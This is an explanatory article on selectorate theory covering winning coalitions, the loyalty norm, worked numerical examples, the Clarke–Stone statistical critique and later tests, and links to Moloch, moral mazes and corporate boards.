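# Selectorate theory: winning coalitions, political power and AI

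## How does the size of a leader's coalition decide what the leader provides?

Selectorate theory holds that whether a government serves the public or a handful of insiders depends on how many people's support its leader needs to stay in power. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set the theory out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). They argue that a leader who needs many supporters can keep them only by providing things that benefit everybody, while a leader who needs few can simply pay them.

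Selectorate theorists have repeatedly used the case of Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he looks like a reformer. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, credits him with supporting a large road and railway building programme in 1886 and an 1889 law that kept children under twelve out of work. In the Congo, during the same years, his private police force, the Force Publique, extracted rubber through slave labour. Its men drew low salaries and earned commissions on what they delivered, and no law restrained them. They tortured and killed people who missed their quotas, and cut off hands to prove the kills for which they claimed rewards. As many as ten million people may have died.

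Leopold ruled both countries at once, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold depended on a popularly elected government in Belgium, but only on his hired gunmen in the Congo. To test whether racism explains the difference instead, he compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also relied on a small circle of backers, looted the country and murdered on a vast scale. His record shows that such a regime can arise without a foreign ruler's racial contempt, but that contempt may still have contributed to Leopold's. A colony also differs from a kingdom in many ways besides the number of people its ruler has to please.

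Calling Leopold's coalition in Belgium "large" needs some care, because only 137,000 of the country's nearly six million people, a little over 2 per cent, could vote early in his reign. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) puts the Force Publique in the Congo at fewer than 20,000 mostly African employees and 400 European officers at its peak. According to The Globalist's *Dateline Congo* (2010), adapted from another of Bueno de Mesquita's books, the Europeans kidnapped and enslaved Congolese to serve as soldiers, so the number of officers is probably the better guide to how few people Leopold had to keep content there.

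### The assumptions and the groups

The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office. They need not be greedy to want this. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) point out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that a politician must hold power to pursue any other aim. Once her position is safe, a leader wants as much money as possible left over to spend as she likes, whether on palaces or hospitals.

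The leader faces a challenger, who tries to take office by offering the leader's supporters a better deal. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of her essential supporters. The winning coalition, of size W, consists of the members of the selectorate whose support she must keep to stay in power. Residents outside the selectorate are the disenfranchised.

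Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count 197 barons and the pope in England's selectorate when Richard I died in 1199. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, but he needed only the support of the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. Formal voting rules can be misleading in democracies too. In many Indian constituencies, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so a party has to satisfy the patron more than the voters behind him. On the researchers' coalition scale from 0 to 1, India scores 0.75, although it generally scores between 0.90 and 0.95 for democracy.

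A leader can reward supporters with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as money, posts or contracts, go only to members of the winning coalition. Public goods, such as clean water, the rule of law or defence, benefit everyone. Most policies provide some of each. A weapons contract, for example, helps to defend the whole country, but it also enriches a crony if the leader awards it without competitive bids.

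### The model, step by step

The 2002 article illustrates the basic intuition with $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs ten supporters, she could instead give them $100 each, which they would prefer. Each supporter's share shrinks as their number grows, and above fifty it falls below $20, so they would prefer the public good. A hundred supporters, for example, would get only $10 each.

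This leaves out the challenger, whose offer determines how much of the $1,000 the leader must spend. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, includes the challenger in a simplified model in his University of Chicago lecture slides, *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*. The government has revenue R. A public good costs p, and every citizen values it at 1. The population is larger than p, so the good is worth more to the country than it costs. The leader announces whether she will buy it and how much she will pay each member of her coalition, and she keeps whatever she doesn't spend. The challenger then makes a counter-offer out of the same R. Each member of the selectorate backs whichever offer is worth more to him, and the leader loses power if even one member of her coalition deserts.

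The challenger is at a disadvantage because he cannot credibly promise anyone a place in his coalition. Members of the leader's coalition know that she will pay them, but once the challenger has won, he can choose whomever he likes. In the model, each member of the selectorate then has the same chance of a place, W/S, so a supporter thinking of deserting the leader has to weight the challenger's private payments by that chance.

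One solves the game backwards, starting with the challenger's best offer. He gets nothing if he loses, so he offers to spend everything. If he spends it all on private goods, each coalition member would get R/W, with a probability of W/S, which is worth R/S. If he buys the public good first, his offer is worth

(R − p)/S + 1

to each member of the selectorate, and this is the better offer whenever p is smaller than S. W has dropped out of the formula. A bigger coalition means a smaller share for each member but a better chance of being one, and in this simple version the two effects cancel exactly.

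The leader only has to match that figure for each of her W supporters. She can do this entirely with private payments, or she can buy the public good, which is worth 1 to each supporter, and cut each private payment by 1. Buying the public good costs her p and saves her W, so she supplies it only when W exceeds p. The number of people outside the coalition who would benefit doesn't affect her choice.

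Suppose that R is 1,000, S is 1,000 and p is 100. The challenger's best offer is the public good plus a one-in-a-thousand claim on each unit of the remaining 900, worth 1.9 in total to each supporter. A leader with a coalition of 10 can match it with 10 × 1.9 = 19 in private goods and keep 981. If she bought the public good instead, she would spend 109 (100 for the good and 0.9 for each supporter) and be 90 poorer. She therefore doesn't provide it, even though it is worth at least 1,000 to the population.

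With a coalition of 500, however, the leader keeps more if she buys the public good. Private payments alone would cost 950. With the public good, she owes each supporter only another 0.9, so she spends 100 + 450 = 550 and keeps 450.

| Selectorate (S) | Coalition (W) | Each supporter must receive | Public good? | Leader spends | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | No | 19 | 981 |
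| 1,000 | 200 | 1.9 | Yes | 280 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.9 | Yes | 550 | 450 |
| 200 | 10 | 5.5 | No | 55 | 945 |

### The loyalty norm and long rule

In the last row of the table, the coalition is still 10, but the selectorate has shrunk from 1,000 to 200, and the amount the leader must give each supporter has risen from 1.9 to 5.5. This is because a deserter now has a one-in-twenty chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, up from one in a hundred. This chance, W/S, is called the loyalty norm. The lower it is, the more a supporter risks by deserting, and the less the leader must give to keep him. When W equals S, switching sides carries no risk, according to *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

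This also underlies Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' explanation of why autocrats outlast democrats. In the model, the incumbent can always match the challenger, so she never loses, whatever the values of W and S. They therefore add the hypothesis that money a leader has not had to spend helps her survive a crisis, because she can use it to compensate her supporters. If so, the leader with 981 unspent can survive a much worse year than the leader with 450. The hypothesis is plausible, but it does not follow from the model. A reviewer of the 2003 book for the Independent Institute felt that it sometimes seems to explain events after the fact instead of deducing them.

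An autocrat's position also grows stronger the longer she rules. A new ruler doesn't yet know whom she can trust, and her supporters know that she may still drop them. Those who survive the early reshuffles grow more confident of their places, so they have more to lose by deserting. In a Harvard talk for the Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita concluded that a leader can therefore spend less to keep her supporters the longer she has been in office.

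The 2002 article puts the average tenure of autocrats at about twice that of democrats. In 2001, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reported that a quarter of autocrats, and virtually no democrats, last more than eight years. Their findings on the first years in office are less consistent. In the 2001 figures, nearly half of democratic leaders are out of office within about a year, compared with about a third of autocrats. But Bueno de Mesquita wrote in 2007 that non-democrats are in more danger than democrats for the first couple of years, and in less danger only after that.

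### What the fuller model adds

The simplified version assumes that everyone has an equal chance of a place in the challenger's coalition. The fuller model, published in 2002 and developed in the 2003 book, gives a reason for this uncertainty. Each member of the selectorate has some affinity for each politician, which can be anything from friendship to a shared ideology. Everyone knows the affinities for the sitting leader. Affinities for the challenger become known only after he takes office, and he then rebuilds his coalition from the people who turn out to like him best. His backers cannot tell in advance whether they will be among them.

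The fuller game also repeats without end. The challenger can now pay the people who bring him to power handsomely in the first round; it is the later rounds that he cannot guarantee. Write m for what the leader spends each round, v(m) for what a coalition member gets out of that spending, and u(m) for what an outsider gets, which is the public goods alone. Write δ for how much people care about the next round relative to this one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). If affinities are very small, the leader must choose m so that

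v(m) = (1 − δ) · v(R) + δ · [(W/S) · v(m) + (1 − W/S) · u(m)]

The left side is what a supporter gets by staying loyal. The right side is what he gets by deserting, which is a share of what the challenger provides in one round of spending everything, followed by a gamble on being in the new coalition.

The more patient people are, the less the leader has to spend, because patient supporters give more weight to the secure future that only she can offer. This result surprised the authors, who write that "patience is not a virtue" here, although it usually helps cooperation in repeated games.

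The public good is also no longer all-or-nothing. Leaders supply a mix of public and private goods, and the public share grows as the size of the winning coalition, W, grows. In an extension, the leader also sets the tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. A leader with a small coalition sets taxes to maximize revenue, even though this shrinks the economy, and compensates her few supporters for what the taxes cost them. Taxes stay lower when the coalition includes most of the population, because the leader would be taking money mostly from the people she has to please.

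These results hold only while W is no more than about half of S, a limit that popular accounts rarely mention. Above that, the leader can survive by denying the challenger a winning coalition, which takes fewer supporters than forming one. If a challenger needs 800 supporters out of 1,000, the leader is safe with 201. Raising W then shrinks the group she has to reward, so she provides fewer public goods. The authors suggest this may be why systems requiring such large majorities are rare.

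### Who wants the coalition to grow

If leaders could design their own institutions, they would choose a small W and a large S, because few people would then have a claim on the budget and each would be easy to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe this arrangement in practice as autocracy with universal suffrage, where elections are rigged but almost anyone could in principle be brought into the inner circle. Leopold's support for universal male suffrage in Belgium is hard to explain on this view, because the reform enlarged the coalition as well as the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the king recognised the limits on a constitutional monarch.

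People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want W to grow. In the model, they also want S to shrink, even if they are disenfranchised themselves. Widening the franchise without increasing W makes the leader's supporters easier to replace, so she can keep their support for less money and spends less on everything, including public goods.

Coalition members want a small S for the same reason. Whether they want a larger W depends on how large it already is. The simplified model cannot show this, because in it a supporter gets 1.9 whether the coalition has 10 members or 500. In the fuller model, each new member dilutes the private goods, but a larger coalition also weakens loyalty, which forces the leader to spend more. When W is small, the dilution outweighs the extra spending, so members want to keep newcomers out. Past a turning point, the extra spending matters more,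 and they want the coalition to keep growing. At Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita compared the resulting curve of members' welfare to the Nike logo, with a short drop followed by a long rise. Once the coalition is large enough, members are better off than they would be even in a tiny one, so none of them gains by shrinking it.

The familiar forms of government fit on the same two scales:

- **Autocracies** with rigged elections have a small W and a large S, so loyalty is strongest there.
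- **Monarchies and military juntas** have a small W and a small S. Supporters are harder to replace and cost more.
- **Democracies** have a large W and a large S, though they differ among themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare gives presidential and party-list systems larger coalitions than parliamentary systems with single-member districts.

Coalition members do better under monarchy or democracy than under autocracy, because W/S is higher in both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues interpret the history of monarchies this way. At first, the king and courtiers agree on keeping the court small. Once the court has grown past the turning point, the courtiers' shares are already small, and they begin to press for further expansion while the king still resists.

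### The five rules

*The Dictator's Handbook* turns all this into advice for rulers. Smith gave the rules at a public talk, the Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), and said that they apply to every organisation, corporations included:

1. Depend on as few people as possible.
2. Draw them from as large a pool as possible.
3. Tax everyone else heavily, though not so heavily that they stop working.
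4. Pay your supporters. Gots, in *Five Simple Rules for Staying in Power*, reports Bueno de Mesquita's stricter wording: just enough to keep them loyal.
5. Never improve the people's lives at your supporters' expense.

Smith's example for the fourth rule was Robert Mugabe, who wrecked Zimbabwe's economy but always paid the senior officers of his army. The fifth rule still allows a leader to spend her own share on the public. The leader in the worked example who keeps 981 could buy the public good and still have 891, and her supporters would have no reason to object. Bueno de Mesquita accepts this, and names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats with a sense of civic duty, but he doesn't think it's safe to count on finding others. In his view, most autocrats keep the money, and some who meant well, including Mao Zedong, spent it on ideas that ruined the people they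 hoped to help.

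## Does the evidence support the theory?

Countries whose leaders need many supporters provide more for their people, on average. It is harder to show that coalition size is the reason, because most of those countries are democracies, which also have a free press, independent courts and other features that could have the same effect.

### Measuring W and S

Nobody has counted how many people's support each ruler needs. For the 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues inferred the number mainly from Polity, a dataset that scores countries' political institutions year by year. The political scientists Clarke and Stone explain the scoring in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2006). A country earns a point for each of four features: its leader comes to power through competition, the post is open to people outside a ruling family, stable political groups compete for influence,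 and the government is civilian. W is the total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it can take only five values. S depends only on the legislature. It is lowest where there is none, higher where the ruler appoints one, and highest where people elect one.

The book calls these measures "crude and primitive" but good enough to reveal broad tendencies. A country with the top score for W meets four conditions for being a democracy, but the score doesn't measure how many supporters its leader needs. W's correlation with Polity's democracy score is 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its correlation with the loyalty norm, W/S, is 0.99. Coalition size and the loyalty norm play different roles in the model, but the tests cannot separate the effect of a large coalition from the effect of weak loyalty because the two measures are so closely correlated.

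### The results of 2003

With these measures, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with 13.5 more years of life expectancy, 20 to 40 per cent less adult illiteracy, and a rise of four to six points on seven-point scales of civil liberties and political rights. Large coalitions were also associated with less war, less corruption and smaller black markets.

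Income per person grew between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points a year faster under the largest coalitions. In a hypothetical comparison, two societies both start with $2,000 a head. After a century, the one with a small coalition still has $2,000 and the one with a large coalition has $23,627. The researchers thought this difference was almost enough to explain the gap between North and South Korea.

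Their most ambitious claim was that W predicted these outcomes better than democracy did when they included both in the same analysis. If so, W measures the part of democracy that produces most of its benefits.

### What residualization did

In the final version of their critique, published in the *American Political Science Review*, Clarke and Stone (2008) objected to how the book had controlled for democracy and income. To estimate how an outcome varies with W among equally democratic countries, a regression must include the democracy score itself. The book instead used residualization. It first predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, and then included only the residual, the part of the score that W and S did not predict.

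A simplified version without S shows why this matters. Suppose that an outcome y depends on W and on democracy, D:

y = a + b·W + c·D + error

Suppose also that D tends to rise with W, so that D = d + g·W + r, where r is the residual. Substituting this for D gives

y = (a + c·d) + (b + c·g)·W + c·r + error

A regression on W and r therefore estimates the effect of W as b + c·g, when the true effect is b. It attributes to W all of the effect that W and democracy share. Leaving democracy out of the regression would give the same estimate for W, so the book's analysis did not control for democracy at all.

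The error can be large, as in the results for savings. The book reported a coefficient of 12.6 on W after residualizing both democracy and income. The term c·g was about −7.8 for democracy and 23.0 for income, which together added 15.2 to the coefficient. Without them, the coefficient is −2.6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Clarke and Stone re-ran the book's regressions with the actual democracy and income scores:

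| Effect of moving W from 0 to 1 | With residuals | With actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, share of GDP | +2.3 points | −4.5 points |
| Yearly growth in income per person | +2.9% | −0.2% (could be chance) |
| Political rights, seven-point scale | +5.9 | +1.2 |
| Adult illiteracy | −36 points | −13 points |
| Life expectancy | +13.5 years | +2.7 years |

Of 70 results, 33 no longer supported the theory. In 28 of these, the effect of W was no longer statistically significant, and in the other five it was significant in the wrong direction. Health and education held up best. Seven of ten health measures and three of four education measures remained significant, though most of the effects shrank. The results on growth, civil liberties and peace, which the book treats as especially important, no longer supported the theory. The three tests of private goods also failed to support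 it. They used black markets, corruption and the size of the construction industry, where payments to friends are easy to hide.

The mathematical point is decisive, but it doesn't settle which test is right. W consists largely of components of the democracy score, so a regression that holds the score fixed can use only the variation in W that remains. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors told Clarke and Stone privately that democracy is itself a product of W. If they are right, controlling for democracy removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Clarke and Stone replied that in that case there was no reason to residualize either. The book could have left democracy out, but then it could not have claimed that W outperforms democracy.

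Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, the share of the electorate that voted for the parties in government. Two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it and 17 were insignificant. I give these results less weight than the main re-analysis, because the data cover only twenty democracies and cannot be used to test the theory's central contrast between small and large coalitions.

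### The reply and the newer tests

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of residualization but not the conclusion drawn from it. They ran new tests without residualization, controlling for the elements of democracy that W doesn't contain. The effect of W was as predicted and statistically significant for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, W explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy.

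These tests are good evidence that the components of W matter more than the rest of the democracy score, but they don't show that the components matter because they enlarge the coalition. We would expect much the same results if open competition instead improved government by exposing bad leaders.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old measure with one that draws on V-Dem, a project that collects detailed ratings of political institutions, many of them from country experts. They tested how well the new indicator and eight common measures of regime type each fitted 30 measures of what governments provide. The new indicator generally fitted better, including among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. This last result helps the theory because a simple divide between democracy and dictatorship cannot explain differences among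 dictatorships.

*Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (*Journal of Politics*, January 2026), is a more recent test. It covers 165 countries from 1970 to 2019 and allows for fixed differences between countries, so its estimates rest on changes within each one. An increase in W from 0.4 to 0.8 went with a rise of about two-fifths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries' scores vary) in public goods and 1.2 standard deviations in freedom of assembly. The second figure is less informative because freedom of assembly is so close to democracy itself. Using Polity's democracy score in place of W gave similar results. That makes the findings more robust, but it doesn't help to separate coalition size from democracy, and the dispute of 2008 remains open.

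### Changing the coalition directly

A laboratory experiment can change the size of the coalition while holding everything else constant. In Bausch (2015), leaders played a game against other groups, divided their winnings within their own group, and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed a large coalition to stay in office relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to pay particular members.

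The experiment also supports the theory's account of loyalty. People who backed a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not, but backers of large-coalition leaders gained no such advantage. Small-coalition leaders also increased their own payoffs over time. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives, but it cannot show how strong the incentives are in a real dictatorship, where a leader can also imprison rivals.

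Wong (2017) comes closer to a real-world experiment by comparing how the provision of public and private goods changed in Hong Kong after the political changes of 1997 with how it changed in Singapore, the control. Public goods increased with coalition size, as the theory predicts, but private goods changed only when supporters' loyalty changed too. The comparison separates coalition size from loyalty, which was not possible with the 2003 data. But it covers only two cities, and the return to Chinese rule changed much more in Hong Kong than the size of the coalition.

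Even a leader who wants to provide public goods may be unable to. Cao and Ward (2014) argue in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* that many such goods require a state that can plan, legislate and enforce, and that leaders who expect to be gone soon have little reason to start slow projects. They tested this on air pollution. They found little support for the original theory, but countries that combined a large coalition with a capable state and a durable regime controlled pollution better than autocracies. This points to a tension within the theory, because large coalitions are supposed to make leaders want public goods but also shorten leaders' time in office, which could discourage investments that take decades to pay off.

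### Public goods or club goods?

Other critics question whether the theory's predictions follow from its assumptions. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the prediction about public goods depends on a few peculiar modelling choices. Using simpler models that keep the core assumptions, they find that leaders with large coalitions will not necessarily provide public goods, though they may be more likely to provide club goods, which everyone in a particular group can enjoy but outsiders cannot. A road that serves only the districts that voted for the government is roughly a club good.

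A small change to the worked example shows how this could happen. The leader with 500 supporters in a selectorate of 1,000 spent 550: 100 on the public good and another 0.9 on each supporter. Suppose she could provide the same benefit as the public good to her supporters alone for 60. The challenger would still do best to offer the public good, because the people he is courting don't know whether they would be in his coalition. The leader must therefore still give each supporter 1.9 in total, but she can now do it for 60 + 450 = 510. She keeps 40 more, and the other 500 members of the selectorate get nothing.

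The benefit of a large coalition to outsiders thus depends on how easily the leader can exclude them. It is hard to clean the air only for supporters, but much easier to repair only their roads. The test by Melnick and colleagues partly addresses this concern, because their main measure of public goods is how equally political groups can use public services. Access was more equal where W was larger. They acknowledge, however, that a country could score well on this measure by giving everyone equally little.

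Arena and Nicoletti also deny that the theory clearly predicts the democratic peace, the tendency of democracies not to fight one another. The 2003 book reported a related finding, that large coalitions make war less likely, but the effect had already reversed direction when Clarke and Stone re-ran the analysis.

### How secure is the inner circle?

In the basic model, supporters are safe if they stay loyal but risk losing their places if they desert. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that elites often keep their power when a ruler falls. If so, deserting is much less risky than the model implies. In the worked example, a leader with ten supporters could keep them by spending 19 of her budget of 1,000. If all ten knew that they would keep their places under the challenger, he could offer them 100 each, and the leader would have to spend her whole budget to match him.

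Staying loyal to a ruler can be dangerous too, as it was for associates of Stalin and Saddam Hussein. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) compares the original model with one in which supporters are as unsure of their future under the present ruler as under a challenger. In the second model, the ruler loses her advantage and has to match the challenger's best offer in full, which leaves her nothing to spend as she likes. The effect is strongest in small coalitions and weakens as they grow.

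This gives supporters a reason to tolerate purges, because the uncertainty forces the ruler to pay them more as long as they survive. Zeilberger's model also implies that rulers who purge their supporters should provide more public goods, which is hard to reconcile with Stalin or Idi Amin. Zeilberger acknowledges the problem and suggests, among other explanations, that such rulers may have weakened their potential challengers so much that they didn't need to make the extra concessions.

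Real coalitions usually lie somewhere between complete security and complete uncertainty, and Melnick and colleagues model how they move from one towards the other. Suppose that a new leader likes a share a of her supporters. In each period, she identifies each supporter she dislikes with probability q and replaces him. After t periods, a supporter's chance of losing his place is

q(1 − a)(1 − q)ᵗ / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ᵗ]

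If she likes half of them and q is 0.2, the chance is 10 per cent at first, about 5 per cent after five periods and 2 per cent after ten.

The evidence fits the prediction that leaders spend less on their supporters over time, but the effect is small. Between a leader's first and tenth years, total provision fell by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation, much less than the difference associated with coalition size. In comparisons of leaders only with their own earlier records, the declines in freedom of assembly and the increases in torture remained significant, but the other results did not.

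All these models assume that an autocracy has an identifiable winning coalition. In a 2015 review of the theory's use for autocracies, Gallagher and Hanson question whether the selectorate and the winning coalition can be derived from a regime's institutional rules. Researchers can estimate from election law how many votes a democratic leader needs, but no law specifies how many generals a dictator can lose and still stay in power. Researchers may have to infer who was essential from who received rewards, which would make the claim that leaders reward their essential supporters circular.

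### Leaders who behave differently under the same rules

Peter Turchin, a scientist who builds mathematical models of history, objects that the theory cannot explain why some generations of leaders behave better than others. In a review of *The Dictator's Handbook*, he contrasts recent American politicians with John F. Kennedy and George H. W. Bush, who both fought in the Second World War. He also criticizes the book for selecting only examples that suit its theory. It opens with Robert Rizzo, the corrupt manager of the small Californian city of Bell, who was the highest-paid city manager in the United States. Turchin asks how typical Rizzo was of other city managers.

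A reader defended the book in the comments, noting that it says some leaders do mean well but are at a disadvantage, much as an employer who paid three times the going wage would tend to lose out to competitors. Turchin answered that Henry Ford had doubled his workers' pay and his business had grown stronger. But if higher pay strengthened the company, it also served Ford's interests, so the example isn't clear evidence against a theory of self-interest.

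Turchin's point about generations is harder to answer. War service is a poor measure of how someone governs, and he offers little other evidence that American leaders have become worse. But if they have, coalition size probably doesn't explain it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 enabled many Black southerners to vote, which, if anything, gave politicians more people to please.

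## Can the theory explain institutions that fail the people in them?

Some institutions survive even though nearly everyone in them would prefer something else. According to selectorate theory, they survive because they benefit the few people whose support keeps the leader in power. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised a different explanation, that a bad arrangement can last without benefiting anyone.

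### Moloch

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, uses the name of an ancient god, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for competition that pushes everyone into an outcome none of them wants. One of his examples is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Everyone hates this, including the leaders, but each person obeys for fear that the others will kill them to avoid being killed themselves.

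Most of his other cases involve rivals. All countries would be better off if they halved their armies together, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion. In general, a competitor who sacrifices something valuable gains an edge only until the others do the same, and by then all of them have lost what they gave up.

Alexander sees one argument for absolute monarchy here. A king has "permanently won all competitions", so he could put things right from above, though the country would then depend on one man's whims. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reject the premise that a king has no competition. In a chapter of *The Dictator's Handbook*, reprinted by Iskyan (2024) in *Holding On To Power*, they argue that even Louis XIV of France needed supporters. When he took control in 1661, the state was nearly bankrupt, and the old aristocrats and generals might have looked for someone better able to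 pay them. Louis opened the court and the officer ranks to new men, which enlarged the selectorate and made each member of his coalition easier to replace. He also made the old nobles spend much of their time at Versailles, where their income depended on his favour.

### Small coalitions have winners

The AI researcher Abram Demski connected the two ideas in *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes*, a December 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Demski read *The Dictator's Handbook* as implying that Moloch is very strong in organisations near the dictatorship end of the scale and relatively weak near the democratic end. When a reader objected that democratic politicians also fall into traps, such as winning votes by demonising their opponents, Demski agreed and stressed the word "relatively".

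But a dictatorship differs from the country of electric shocks because some people gain from it. If the selectorate of 1,000 in the earlier example is the whole population, then enlarging the coalition from 10 to 500 would make everyone else better off by 1,431 in total, while the leader would lose 531 of the 981 she keeps. The net gain would be 900, but she has a strong reason to prevent the change.

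The two situations call for different reforms. People in the first country need only a believable signal that everyone will stop at once, and nobody would oppose the change. In the second, better communication wouldn't change the dictator's interests. In principle, the citizens could offer her 600 to accept the larger coalition, and both sides would gain. But she couldn't make them pay once they controlled the budget, so she has no reason to trust the offer. Reform has to come from people who can overrule her, or from insiders who expect to do better in a larger coalition.

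She still stays in power partly because other people fail to coordinate. Her ten supporters receive only 19 between them and could demand far more if they bargained together, but she can easily replace any one of them who demands more alone. Outsiders have a similar problem, because a successful uprising would benefit even those who stayed at home, while those who took part would bear the risk.

But competition is weaker in the dictatorship. The dictator could easily afford the public good, so competition isn't what stops her from providing it. Democratic leaders face more competitive pressure, but it pushes them towards things that many people want. Alexander makes a similar point about elections, though he warns that they don't always reward good policy. For example, he thinks shorter prison sentences would be good policy, but politicians avoid them for fear of looking soft on crime. Demski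 may be right that small-coalition organisations treat people worse, but Moloch is a poor name for the cause.

### Few supporters or many levels?

Other writers think Alexander exaggerates how often competition destroys what people value. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay on the blog Nintil, argues that he seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that niceness would have a chance if they were only 95 per cent selfish. Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes through Alexander's examples and finds most of them under control. For instance, military budgets are mostly moderate, and few states seize most of their people's wealth.

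Mowshowitz makes an exception for middle managers in large corporations. His account, condensed in *Mazes Sequence Summary* (2020), draws on *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's book about managers at major American companies. Too many managers compete for too few promotions, and above a certain level their superiors assume that all of them are equally good at the work, so success depends on devotion to the contest. Managers give up their hobbies, their principles and time with their families, partly to show potential allies that nothing else will distract them. Those who win promote people like themselves. A business that loses money in an ordinary competitive market can leave, but these managers would lose their status, their connections and much of what they know about the company, so they stay and keep losing. Mowshowitz thinks that even those who become chief executive end up worse off.

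This is much closer to Moloch than a dictatorship is. Demski contrasted it with *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which people understand their interests and pursue them successfully. Demski also reads the book as blaming the small number of people each boss has to satisfy, whereas Mowshowitz blames the number of levels in the hierarchy.

The two features are hard to separate, because a hierarchy gets deeper as each manager's team gets smaller. A company of 10,000 people needs four levels below the chief executive if every manager has ten subordinates, and six if every manager has five. Demski's best test case is an elected president at the head of a deep bureaucracy. Selectorate theory predicts a fairly benign government, since the president answers to many voters. Mowshowitz's account predicts that the bureaucracy will be about as dysfunctional as a company with the same number of levels. Both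 predictions could be true if voters get reasonable policies while officials have miserable careers.

A weakness of Demski's version of the theory, though, is that subordinates usually aren't supporters in the theory's sense. A manager with fifty subordinates needs her own boss's approval to keep her job, not her subordinates' votes. Giving her a larger team would make the hierarchy flatter without enlarging anyone's winning coalition.

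Selectorate theory therefore recommends giving more people the power to remove the boss, for example by letting employees elect some of the board, whereas Mowshowitz recommends changing the organisation itself. In *Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom* (2020), he proposes fewer levels of management, smaller organisations that do fewer things, and a personal stake in results for as many people as possible. He would also dismiss people who play office politics, and periodically replace whole organisations with new ones. However, smaller organisations have to buy more of what they need from others, and with fewer levels, managers may have too many subordinates to keep track of their work. Mowshowitz also hasn't measured whether having many levels causes the damage. His main evidence is Jackall's description of managers' lives, which shows that such companies exist but can't show how common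 they are.

### The boardroom

*The Dictator's Handbook* treats the chief executive of a company as its leader. The shareholders are the selectorate, though only the large ones have much chance of a seat on the board. The winning coalition is the board and a few senior managers, often no more than 10 to 15 people. Salaries, perks and stock options are the private goods. Dividends and a higher share price count as public goods because they benefit every shareholder.

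The book's main example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 1999. She inherited a board of 14, including three relatives of the company's founders and three current or retired employees. The board shrank to 11 members a year later and to 10 by 2001. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret this as an application of their first rule, which is to depend on as few people as possible. In September 2001 she announced a merger with the computer maker Compaq. Two of the founders' sons competed with her for other shareholders' votes and lost. The share price had risen from $53 just before her appointment to about $78 in 2000, but it was about $20 when the board forced her out in February 2005.

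The founders' families had so much money in the company that they cared more about the share price than about any benefits of sitting on the board. In the basic model, a small coalition leads to private goods, but the members of a small coalition may prefer public goods if they receive a large enough share of them.

However, the case is a weak test of the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith can explain the shrinking board as a leader's attempt to secure her position, and her removal as the result of disappointing her supporters. A simpler explanation is that she did the job badly, as Fortune (2015) concluded.

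Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, looked for the same pattern in a random sample of 372 American companies and in 91 that regulators or investors had accused of fraud. They estimated coalition size partly from the number of officers and directors, and partly from the number of officers who received stock. Among the companies without fraud allegations, having three more coalition members was associated with a fall in private rewards from about 4 to 3 per cent of all benefits, and with about 10 per cent more growth in market value.

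The growth result is open to doubt. Fast growth may lead a company to appoint more officers, rather than the reverse. The effects also weakened when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, but changes within a company are hard to detect with only about three years of data on each. A 1996 study by David Yermack found that larger boards reduced a company's value.

One drawback of larger coalitions was that chief executives who depended on them were more likely to commit fraud, as the researchers had predicted. Their jobs are less secure, so they have more reason to hide bad results. Before the frauds, senior managers were earning less than the model predicted for companies like theirs, which suggests that many were trying to save their jobs, not just to get rich.

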